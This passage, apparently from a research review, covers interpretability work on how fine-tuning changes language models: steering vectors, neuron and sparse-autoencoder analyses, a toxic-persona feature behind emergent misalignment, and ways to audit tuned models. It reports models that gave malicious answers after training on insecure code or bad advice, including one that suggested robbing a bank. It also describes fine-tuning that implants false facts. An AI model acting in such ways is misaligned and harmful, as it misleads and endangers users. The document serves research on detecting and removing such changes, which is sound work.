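A vector can reproduce a tuned model's behaviour exactly without resembling the change that fine-tuning made to the activations. Suppose a model has three activations, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, its output depends only on $h_1 + h_2$, and fine-tuning adds 2 to $h_2$. The steering vector $(2, 0, 0)$ has the same effect on the output, although it is at right angles to the real change, $(0, 2, 0)$. The vector $(2, 0, 7)$ also has this effect, because the output doesn't depend on $h_3$. The sufficiency test can't distinguish these vectors from the real change, but the gentler necessity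 test can, because restoring the base model's value of $h_1$ has no effect on the tuned model.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this. For small shifts, adding $\alpha v$ to the activations changes the output by approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ gives the sensitivity of the output to each activation. If some nonzero vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ leaves the effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. The proof relies on the linear approximation and on such a $v_0$ existing. The vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ are equivalent on every prompt only if $J v_0 = 0$ holds for the same $v_0$ on every prompt.

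Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. They steered two models on five traits, including formality and politeness, and found that adding a random perpendicular vector to $v$ barely changed the trait scores. We would expect this even if only one direction mattered, because a random direction hardly overlaps with any particular one. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in the Llama model, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) but gave similar scores. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

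The evidence from image models is more direct, because the vectors clearly worked there. Meral and colleagues fitted vectors for writing words in images, using two different starting points. The two resulting sets had a cosine similarity of only 0.33, but they raised the reward by almost the same amount, 0.317 and 0.324.

Some directions work better than others. At layers 14 and 15 of the Qwen mathematics model, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors that had to be at right angles to the original ones, and neither matched the original's performance. Even if a vector reproduces a behaviour, that doesn't establish that the tuned model uses that vector.

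## What changes in neurons and features when a model is fine-tuned?

A steering vector represents the shift in a layer's activations as a single change. Researchers can also break that shift down into changes in neurons, which are part of the model's architecture, or in features, which a separate network learns from the activations. Studies of neurons have mostly found many small effects, while several studies of features have found a few large ones.

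### Half of the neurons move towards toxicity

The output of a feedforward block is a sum over its neurons,

$$\sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is a vector that belongs to neuron $i$, and $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, which sets how strongly the block adds that vector to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 such neurons.

Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed that DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by reducing the activations of a few neurons whose vectors promote swear words and insults. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They found a direction for toxicity by training a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the last layer's activations. They then took the 256 neurons whose vectors were most closely aligned with that direction and, in the untuned model, set each neuron's activation to its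 average after DPO. If the explanation were right, this should have made the model's continuations of 1,199 provocative prompts about as harmless as DPO did.

They did not. The table shows how much this and two other interventions reduced toxicity, as a share of the reduction from DPO.

| Model | 256 toxic neurons | All neurons that moved away from toxicity | Subtracting the toxicity direction |
|---|---|---|---|
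| GPT-2 Medium | 24% | 121% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 94% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 117% | 50% |

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how far DPO had moved each neuron's contribution, $m_i v_i$, along the toxicity direction. Between 52% and 58% of neurons had moved away from toxicity and the rest towards it, so the improvement is the difference between two large opposing totals. They sorted the neurons that moved away into four groups, by whether the neuron's vector pointed towards or against toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups (239,460 neurons in Llama) came close to DPO's effect in two models and exceeded it in the other two.

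This is the strongest evidence that a fine-tuned behaviour can have many small causes, though parts of it are weaker than they look. Random changes would also move about half of the neurons towards toxicity and half away from it. The four groups leave out every neuron that moved towards toxicity, which probably explains why patching those groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did. Patching 239,460 neurons at once also doesn't show how many of them matter.

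In a more convincing experiment, they used no activations from the DPO model and instead changed 55% of the neurons' activations by just 1% each, always in the direction that lowers toxicity. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, so very small changes are enough if they are coordinated.

But a single direction coordinates these neurons. When Yang and colleagues tried three toxicity directions in GPT-2 Medium, the same neuron could point towards toxicity along one and against it along another, and the four groups no longer made sense. Subtracting one vector from the last layer's activations also achieved between half and nearly all of DPO's reduction in toxicity (last column of the table), which makes it hard to call this behaviour change simply diffuse.

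*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found a more concentrated effect when it ranked neurons by how much DPO had changed them. It copied the activations of the 20,000 most changed neurons from a DPO-trained model into the SFT model it started from, which recovered over 90% of the safety improvement. Copying the activations of 20,000 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The 20,000 neurons are 3% to 6% of each model's total, so they are few only relative to the model's size.

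### How sparse autoencoders and crosscoders work

Many researchers prefer the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to single neurons. An SAE takes in the activation vector $h$ of one token at one layer and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = \sum_j z_j d_j + c.$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The vector $d_j$ is the feature's direction, and $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $h$. Training minimises

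$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j\|d_j\|.$$

The squared error is lower when the reconstruction is more accurate. The other term, an L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, so only a few are active for any one token.

A researcher can pass the activations of a base and a tuned model through the same SAE and see which features have become more active. However, an SAE trained on the base model may have no entry for a concept that only the tuned model represents. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2024, learns one dictionary from both models. It takes in both models' activations for the same token and computes a single set of feature activations $z_j$, but gives each feature two directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, one for reconstructing each model. The loss adds up the two reconstruction errors and the penalty

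$$\lambda\sum_j z_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, training should shrink its base direction to zero. The usual score for this is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right),$$

which is 1 if the base direction has no length, 0.5 if the two lengths are equal, and 0 if the chat direction has no length. Researchers class features that score above 0.9 as chat-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and those below 0.1 as base-only.

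### Most of the chat-only features were artefacts

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version. The crosscoder marked 3,176 features as chat-only, but most were artifacts of the L1 penalty.

The penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, with $z_j = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. For a concept of strength $s$, the length $x$ that minimises $(s-x)^2 + 0.8x$ is $s - 0.4$, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction therefore has length 0.6 and the base direction has length 0. This gives the feature a score of 1, although the true strengths would give 0.8, which is too low to count as chat-only.

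The penalty also allows the crosscoder to split a shared concept into two features, one chat-only and one base-only. If the two are always active together, their total penalty is exactly the same as that of a single feature with a direction in each model, so training does not favor the single feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

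To detect these errors, they took each supposed chat-only feature and tested whether its chat direction also helps to explain the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\|\beta\, z_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\right\|^2.$$

They computed $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations. If the ratio of the base model's value to the chat model's is near 0, the concept really is specific to the chat model, and if it is near 1, both models have it. Repeating the calculation on the reconstruction and on the reconstruction error shows which of the two mistakes occurred, because a shrunken feature ends up in the error, while other features reconstruct a split feature.

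The proposed remedy, BatchTopK, has no L1 penalty, so nothing pushes weak directions towards zero length. For each batch of tokens, it keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, so splitting a concept in two uses two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features found this way passed the test, including features for requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings.

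Minder and colleagues then measured how much of the chat model's behaviour the features could restore. They added features to the base model's activations at the middle layer, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured the KL divergence between its predictions and the real chat model's. All the features together closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start. They also split the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features in half by score. Near the start of a response, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring one.

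Out of a dictionary of more than 70,000 features, 1,588 restore half of the difference at the start of a response. Over full responses, however, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct restored slightly more of the difference than the features did. A count of features therefore leaves out a lot, no matter how carefully the researcher removes the artefacts.

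The change also looks concentrated at certain positions in the text. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mostly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone restored at least as much behaviour as the 1,588 features did.

Features can also change when behaviour hardly does. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small chat models with six preference methods. DPO mostly rotated the directions of shared features and ORPO weakened them, though the effects differed between model families. ORPO badly damaged two of the models, but none of the other methods changed a model's average score on a ten-point chat test by more than 0.3.

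### Thousands of features for one reasoning habit

Reasoning training is a broad change too. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's long worked solutions. At each layer, they kept the base model's feedforward block and trained a sparse network beside it to supply the difference between that block's output and the tuned block's. Together these networks have about 229,000 features, each of which therefore describes part of the change.

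Only 9% of the features had an obvious connection to reasoning. About 48% concerned ordinary language, such as punctuation and common words, and 37% concerned technical content. Hu and colleagues then traced a single habit, the model's tendency to write "wait" and reconsider, to 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these features more than halved the length of the model's answers and did not lower accuracy on three of four tests.

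The share of an effect that a group of features explains again depends on whether researchers add the group or remove it. Hu and colleagues found that answers averaged 5,712 tokens longer with the full set of features than with a stripped-down version. Adding only the reasoning features produced 48% of that increase, but removing them from the full set eliminated 77% of it.

### One to three features for a narrow change

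Crosscoders have trouble with narrow fine-tuning, which might teach a model one false fact. Such a change adds very little to the reconstruction error, so the features that compete for the limited places are mostly ones that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, corrected for this by reserving 80% of the dictionary for differences between the models and adding a loss that only those features can reduce:

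$$\left\|\left(h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{base}}\right)-\sum_{j\in N} z_j\left(d_j^{\text{tuned}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2,$$

where $N$ is the reserved set. They also included texts that one of the two models had written, so that the training data contained more of what distinguishes them.

In tests on ten narrowly tuned models with up to 9 billion weights, the method found at least one feature in each that could steer the trained behaviour, while older crosscoders found one in only four to six of the models. One to three features were usually enough. For example, one model had learned from synthetic documents that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, and adding a single feature's direction to the base model made it endorse this claim. The result was weakest for subliminal learning, where steering the base model with the feature from a model that had learned to prefer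 cats made it express affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

The count of one to three features partly reflects the design, because Kassem and colleagues examined only the three highest-ranked features for each model. They also counted a feature as a success if steering with it changed the behaviour in the expected way, even if it didn't account for most of the change from fine-tuning. To check for false discoveries, they compared two identical copies of Llama and found no features that stood out. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because there were no differences to find. A harder test would compare Llama with a copy whose weights had been changed randomly by as much as fine-tuning changes them.

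Some narrow changes seem to be very simple. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, fine-tuned models to name a favourite animal, and the preference consisted of a higher probability for the first fragment of the animal's name. Banning that fragment from the output blocked this effect. Models given only an instruction to love the animal expressed the preference in many more ways, and new ones appeared as the researchers banned the old ones.

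### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

The best evidence for a few large effects comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

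To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers through the model before and after fine-tuning, and shortlisted the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. They then steered the original model with each feature and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

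The most effective feature, called the toxic persona, is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave much better. The increase in this feature's activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, much as shifts along Anthropic's persona vectors tracked other traits.

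Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. These characters also behave badly in other ways. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, describes an experiment on Gemma 2 2B that fits both this account and the earlier explanation of spillover. Removing the half of the training data whose features lay closest to toxic ones reduced the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57, a larger reduction than removing random examples produced.

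Still, the toxic persona is only part of the change. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend illegal actions but didn't make it state more falsehoods, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did make it state more. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no mixture matched the effect of any single feature. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and also found more than one pattern. Some of the harmful models described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned.

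Picking the best ten of 1,000 candidates could exaggerate their effects, as in a genome scan. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models and found that 7% to 27% of features had shifted, with a small fraction accounting for most of the total shift. As a control, they also steered three of the models with random features from the 200 that had shifted most. These caused misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen because their descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, so the effect is real and specific to certain features.

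The same study gives reasons not to treat such a feature as the cause of the change. How far a feature had shifted didn't predict how well it steered the model. Steering with the strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning never made more than 35% misaligned, so steering must have pushed the model further than training did. The features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also couldn't be used to remove it consistently from the fine-tuned models.

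### Other features can take over

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested whether emergent misalignment depends on particular features changing during training. They selected 20 features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and repair misalignment, then fine-tuned the model on bad advice with a penalty for moving any of the 20 in the harmful direction. The penalty cut emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects, while blocking random features didn't reduce it. The models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on. The 20 features came from a model trained only on financial advice, but blocking them also worked for the other subjects.

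For a short training run, 20 features out of more than 60,000 carry most of the side effect. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, the misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. It also came back when they froze all the layers above the one with the blocked features. Replacing that layer's activations with the base model's removed the misalignment, so it was still passing through that layer, but not through the blocked features. They searched again and found more features there that could steer the behaviour, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower.

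As with the interchangeable sets of weights in RL, the original 20 features may be the easiest route for gradient descent but not the only one. An estimate of the number of causes can therefore depend on how long training lasted.

### Why the counts differ so much

| Study | What training changed | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kassem and colleagues | One fact, game or habit | Crosscoder features | 1 to 3 can steer the behaviour |
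| Wang and colleagues | Bad advice or insecure code | SAE features | 10 steer misalignment, one most strongly |
| Minder and colleagues | General chat | Crosscoder features | 1,588 close half the gap early in a response |
| Hu and colleagues | Long reasoning | Adapter features | 5,600 produce one habit |
| *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* | Safety | Neurons | 20,000 recover over 90% of the effect |
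| Yang and colleagues | Toxicity | Neurons | 57,501 to 239,460 match DPO roughly |

Among the studies of features, counts are higher when training is broader, as we would expect if each new skill or habit needs some features of its own. But breadth can't explain all the counts in the table, because reducing toxicity is a fairly narrow aim and has the highest count.

The choice of unit, neurons or directions, probably matters more. A direction in the residual stream usually overlaps slightly with the vectors of very many neurons, so a change along one direction can appear as a small change in nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues' results show this for toxicity. Changing most neurons by 1% made the models much less toxic, and so did subtracting a single vector.

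The methods also differ in which effects they can detect. An SAE or crosscoder is trained to describe each activation with few features, so it tends to represent a diffuse change with only a few. Researchers then shorten the list of features further, as in the search for the toxic persona, and each cut discards small effects, as the LOD threshold does in a genome scan. The neuron studies were not biased towards small counts in this way, but their counts are upper limits, because they patched large groups of neurons without finding the smallest group that would have the same effect.

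SAE features with large effects can also be unstable across training runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined SAEs for ten models and found a set of features, about 1% of the active ones, that almost never reappeared when the SAE was retrained. Removing features from this set did 2 to 66 times as much damage as their number would suggest, and in the worst-affected models they topped the ranking of important features. *Aligned Training* (2026) also reports that a substantial fraction of features in modern SAEs are close to uninterpretable noise. A short list of important features is more credible if a second SAE, trained from a different random start, produces the same list.

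None of these studies measured the effects of neurons and features on the same behaviour in the same tuned model. Doing so would take fairly few resources. A researcher could take one misaligned model, restore its neurons to their original activations in order of importance, do the same with its features, and compare how quickly the misalignment disappears as more are restored.

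## How can many small weight changes produce one large activation shift?

Fine-tuning often makes small changes to millions of weights, yet adding one vector to the activations can sometimes reproduce much of the new behaviour. Both can be true because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. Small changes to these outputs add up when they point in the same direction, while unrelated changes spread out over thousands of dimensions.

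### Adding up 32 layers

Suppose a model has 32 layers and a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Fine-tuning changes each layer's output by a random vector of length 1, plus a push of 0.1 along a direction $u$ that all the layers share. The push is easy to miss in any one layer because it makes up only 1% of the squared length of that layer's change. Comparing two layers doesn't reveal it either, because their changes have an average cosine similarity of only 0.01. The cosine similarity of two unrelated vectors typically differs from zero by more than that (0.016).

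Over 32 layers, the pushes along $u$ add up to 3.2. The random parts add up to a vector of length $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$, but its component along any other given direction is only about $\sqrt{32/4096} \approx 0.09$. A later layer that reads $u$ receives a signal about 36 times as strong as one that reads some other direction. If the behaviour depends only on $u$, the effective number of effects is 32 when counted by layer and 1 when counted by activation direction.

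Averaging over texts can make the shift look simpler than it is. The total shift in this example has a cosine of only 0.49 with $u$ on a single text. If the random parts differ from text to text, averaging over 100 texts shrinks them to a tenth of their length and raises the cosine to 0.98. Researchers often compute steering vectors as averages, so these vectors may miss more complicated changes on individual texts.

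The result also depends on how well the layers agree. If $s_l$ is the push from layer $l$, the squared length of the sum is

$$\Big\|\sum_l s_l\Big\|^2 = \sum_l \|s_l\|^2 + \sum_{l\neq m} s_l\cdot s_m.$$

There are 32 squared lengths but 992 products between different layers, so even weak agreement makes a difference:

| Directions of the 32 pushes | Length of their sum |
|---|---|
| All the same | 3.2 |
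| 24 one way, 8 the opposite way | 1.6 |
| Different, with a cosine of 0.1 between any two | 1.15 |
| Unrelated | 0.57 |
| 16 one way, 16 the opposite way | 0 |

When there are many neurons, a small majority moving in the same direction is enough to produce a large net shift. Suppose 55% of Llama's 459,000 neurons each moved one unit away from toxicity and the rest moved one unit towards it, roughly the split Yang and colleagues found after DPO. The net shift would be about 46,000 units, compared with about 680 if each neuron's direction were random.

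### Why the layers might agree

Gradient descent can train many layers to push the residual stream in similar directions. Layer 5's output is still in the stream at layer 25, along with anything the layers in between have computed from it. If moving the stream along $u$ would lower the loss, most layers can contribute by adding a little more of $u$. Their contributions are unlikely to align perfectly, because later layers also transform what earlier layers add. Consistent with this, Sinii and colleagues found that steering vectors trained at different layers caused similar shifts by the end of the network, except for the vector at the last layer.

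Spreading the shift over many layers also requires a smaller change, as measured by squared length. Shifting the activation by 3.2 in a single layer would take a change with a squared length of 10.24, while 32 shifts of 0.1 have a combined squared length of 0.32. Gradient descent found the smallest update in the earlier example with four weights, and in a simple additive model it would spread this shift over the layers for the same reason.

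Frank (2026) makes a related argument about heavily connected gene networks and neural networks in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*. Spare dimensions allow many equally good solutions, and learning is more likely to reach the kinds that occupy large regions of the space. There are many more ways to divide a shift among 32 layers than to put it all in one, so a diffuse update shouldn't surprise us. However, Frank's argument is theoretical and concerns how well networks cope with new situations, so it only indirectly supports a claim about fine-tuning.

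Researchers could measure the agreement directly by giving each tuned layer and its base version the same activations from the base model and recording how the outputs differ. They would then compare each layer's difference with the sum of the other 31. Using the sum of all 32 would exaggerate the agreement, because that sum includes the layer itself. Even 32 random vectors of length 1 would have an average component of 0.18 along their own sum. When each is compared with the sum of the other 31, random vectors average zero, while the layers in the illustration average about 0.05.

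### Many genes acting through a few

Geneticists proposed the omnigenic model to explain a similar puzzle. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, estimated that more than 100,000 DNA variants independently affect human height, and that the median variant is associated with a difference of 0.14 millimetres. Many variants that affect a trait are near genes with no obvious connection to it. In schizophrenia, genes active in many tissues accounted for more of the heritability than brain-specific genes, but only because there are more of them. Genes active mainly outside the brain contributed little or nothing.

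Boyle and colleagues proposed that a modest number of "core" genes affect a trait directly, while the other genes active in the same cells are "peripheral" and affect it by changing how the core genes work. Cells are so interconnected that almost any active gene influences a core gene. Each influence is tiny, but peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so together they can account for most of the trait's heritability.

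Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a trait $Y$ depends on the activity of $M$ core genes, and one more unit of activity in gene $j$ changes it by $\gamma_j$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sum_j \gamma_j^2 V_j + \sum_{j\neq k}\gamma_j\gamma_k C_{jk} + \text{non-genetic variance},$$

where $V_j$ is the genetic variance in the activity of gene $j$, and $C_{jk}$ is the genetic covariance between genes $j$ and $k$. The genetic part has the same form as the sum over layers, with $M$ terms for single genes and almost $M^2$ for pairs.

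About 70% of the genetic variance in a typical gene's activity comes from variants far from that gene. If a trait's core genes vary independently, variants near them account for about 30% of its heritability. But suppose there are 100 core genes with equal effects and variances, and any two have a genetic correlation of 0.1. The covariances between genes then contribute 9.9 times as much to the trait's genetic variance as the genes' individual variances do, and the share from variants near core genes falls to about 3%.

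Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for such coordination is limited. In blood, positive and negative genetic correlations between genes are about equally common, so the pair terms would mostly cancel unless the signs of the correlations tend to match the directions of the genes' effects on the trait. Coordination does seem to occur in some cases. For example, one variant associated with type 2 diabetes changes the activity of the gene KLF14 and also influences 385 other genes in fat tissue.

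Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*. They used data from an experiment that reduced the activity of thousands of genes, one at a time, in a line of blood cancer cells. For each gene, they compared how reducing its activity affected HBA1, a haemoglobin gene, with how losing it affects the amount of haemoglobin in people's red blood cells. The two effects were correlated across 9,498 genes. Of the ten genes with the largest effects in people, seven had a detectable effect on HBA1, all in the predicted direction. This is good evidence that many genes can affect a trait through a single gene, though for some other groups of genes the directions at first seemed inconsistent.

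### What counts as core?

Critics of the omnigenic model mostly object to the idea of a core gene. Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues (2018) argue in *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model* that a disease may have so many core genes that we couldn't distinguish it from a disease with none. They also point out that the size of a variant's effect is a poor guide to a gene's importance, since many approved drugs act on genes whose common variants barely change disease risk. In their view, "omnigenic" describes the same genetic architecture as the infinitesimal model and adds nothing useful. Liu and colleagues reply that the infinitesimal model doesn't explain how the variants produce the trait, which is a fair answer if core genes exist. Geneticist David Goldstein, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait*,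 was not sure that diseases have to act through core genes.

The definition of a core gene has also changed. Boyle and colleagues suggested several definitions, including genes with the strongest effects when damaged and genes with an understandable link to the disease, and accepted that some diseases might have no core genes. Liu and colleagues settled on genes whose products affect the trait without acting through another gene. PCSK9 is an important target for cholesterol drugs, but this definition makes it peripheral because it works by breaking down another gene's product.

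*Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* (Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun, 2025) used machine learning to predict the core genes for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. About a third of the experimental changes to other genes affected the predicted core genes differently from peripheral ones, which suggests that the core genes are regulated together. But the program used maps of gene regulation to choose the core genes, so it may have favoured genes that respond together. The paper's simulations also suggested that core genes often interact, whereas Liu and colleagues' formula assumes that the genes' effects add.

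In a language model, the closest equivalent of a core gene is an activation direction that later layers use to produce the behaviour. The changed weights are like peripheral genes if they affect the behaviour only by moving activations along a few such directions. The analogy covers only how the causes produce the outcome, not how they arise, because gradient descent coordinates the weight changes, whereas people inherit a largely random mixture of genetic variants.

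Under Liu and colleagues' definition, peripheral genes should no longer matter once the core genes are fixed. A researcher could test the parallel in a tuned model by keeping all the tuned weights but holding the activations along the proposed core directions at the base model's values, at every layer and token. If the tuned behaviour mostly survives, those directions are not its core, and if no small set of directions passes the test, the parallel fails for that behaviour. The researcher has to decide in advance what counts as small, because holding all 4,096 dimensions at their base values would remove almost any tuned behaviour. Wray and colleagues raise the equivalent objection about genes.

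Blank and colleagues' experiment on the preference for cats comes close to this test. Restoring one direction to its original value removed more than half of the effect, but not all. The rest may depend on a few other directions, or it may not be reducible to a small set.

### A simple path through complicated matrices

A model's weights can also look simple or complicated depending on whether we examine the whole network or one matrix at a time. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) trained 15 small transformers (0.3 to 2.2 million weights) on arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. Each learned to calculate $x+y$, $xy$ and $x^2+y^2$. Such models first memorise their training examples, then much later begin, quite suddenly, to solve new ones.

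Xu computed each matrix's update by subtracting its random starting weights from its final weights. Keeping only the 64 strongest singular directions of each update gave accuracies from 3% to 87%. Good performance generally required at least 80 to 100 directions per matrix, out of a maximum of 128 or 256.

Xu then treated all the weights as one long vector and used saved checkpoints to find the main directions in which it moved during training. Two to six of these directions were enough to recover 95% of the original accuracy on every task. Removing any one of the first three ruined accuracy on all three tasks, so the directions didn't correspond to separate skills.

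These few components are not comparable with a few singular directions, because each component changes every matrix, and its change to a matrix can have full rank. Any update would count as a single component if we used the update itself as the unit.

A random walk would also look simple by this measure. If there are far more weights than checkpoints and the checkpoints are evenly spaced, the first component of a random walk accounts for about 81% of the variance measured from its starting point, and the first five account for 96%. In Xu's models, the first component accounted for 90% to 97%, which is only somewhat higher.

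The two methods also keep different amounts of the update. In the narrower models, 64 directions per matrix keep about 90% of its squared size, while five trajectory components probably keep more than 96%. This may explain part of the gap in accuracy, but not all of it. In the smallest model, a stronger penalty on large weights lowered the accuracy with 64 directions from 67% to 3.5%, although it hardly changed how the update's size was spread over directions. The weak directions evidently mattered there, and they could also matter in the 32-layer illustration, where the shared push is such a small part of each layer's change that keeping only the strongest directions might remove it.

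Xu's models learned an exact algorithm from random starting weights. A language model that already has most of the mechanisms it needs may need fewer directions per matrix, and in Cai and colleagues' RL experiments one enlarged direction per matrix was enough. Xu leaves open whether a pretrained language model's training path also follows a few main directions. Checking this would require checkpoints saved during the model's training.

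## What do few or many effects imply for auditing a fine-tuned model?

An auditor may want to detect that fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour, name the change, predict what the model will do on new inputs, or remove the change. A change with many small causes is much harder to remove, but not necessarily harder to detect.

### Detecting a change

If the auditor knows which behaviour to test, the number of causes hardly matters. In the earlier cross with 32 equal layers, a scan of 400 hybrids would find only one or two of the layers. But sending 200 requests to the base model and 200 to the tuned one would usually reveal the total difference of about 23 points, because its standard error is only 5 points.

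An auditor usually doesn't know what to test, but can look for hints about the training data by comparing the original and fine-tuned models' activations on ordinary text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this works surprisingly well when the fine-tuning was narrow. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of web text, recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the models at each position.

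The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the averages often indicated the subject of the fine-tuning. To read an average vector, the researchers used Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt about repeating tokens so that the model's next token shows what the vector represents. They also steered the tuned model with the vector while it answered unrelated requests.

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts. The others had been trained to give bad advice, keep a word secret in a guessing game, or express a love of cats. At the most informative token position, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training. Steering produced text much like the training data. For example, when prompted for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat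 model produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee".

An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. A second language model, with access to the answer, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant that the agent had found the general topic, and a grade of 4 or more usually meant that it had also found specific details.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
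|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and up to 5 questions | 91% of models | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Up to 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The traces probably come from overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a constant push towards cake lowers the loss on all of them. When Minder and colleagues restored the base model's component along the average difference, the tuned models predicted their training documents less well, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text. Using differences between activations at random positions instead had little effect.

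Mixing one part ordinary text with ten parts fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces. At that ratio, the trace disappeared in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost much less of what they had learned. With equal parts, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting.

A missing trace doesn't mean that the behaviour has many causes. With mixed data, the model can learn to represent cake only when the text is about baking. That change could still involve a single direction that is inactive on most web text.

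Comparing outputs is more robust than comparing activations when ordinary text is mixed into the fine-tuning data. For each position in ordinary text, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears in the lists. Over 30,000 positions (30 in each of 1,000 texts), a shift too small to change any single answer can stand out. The method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data.

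### Naming it

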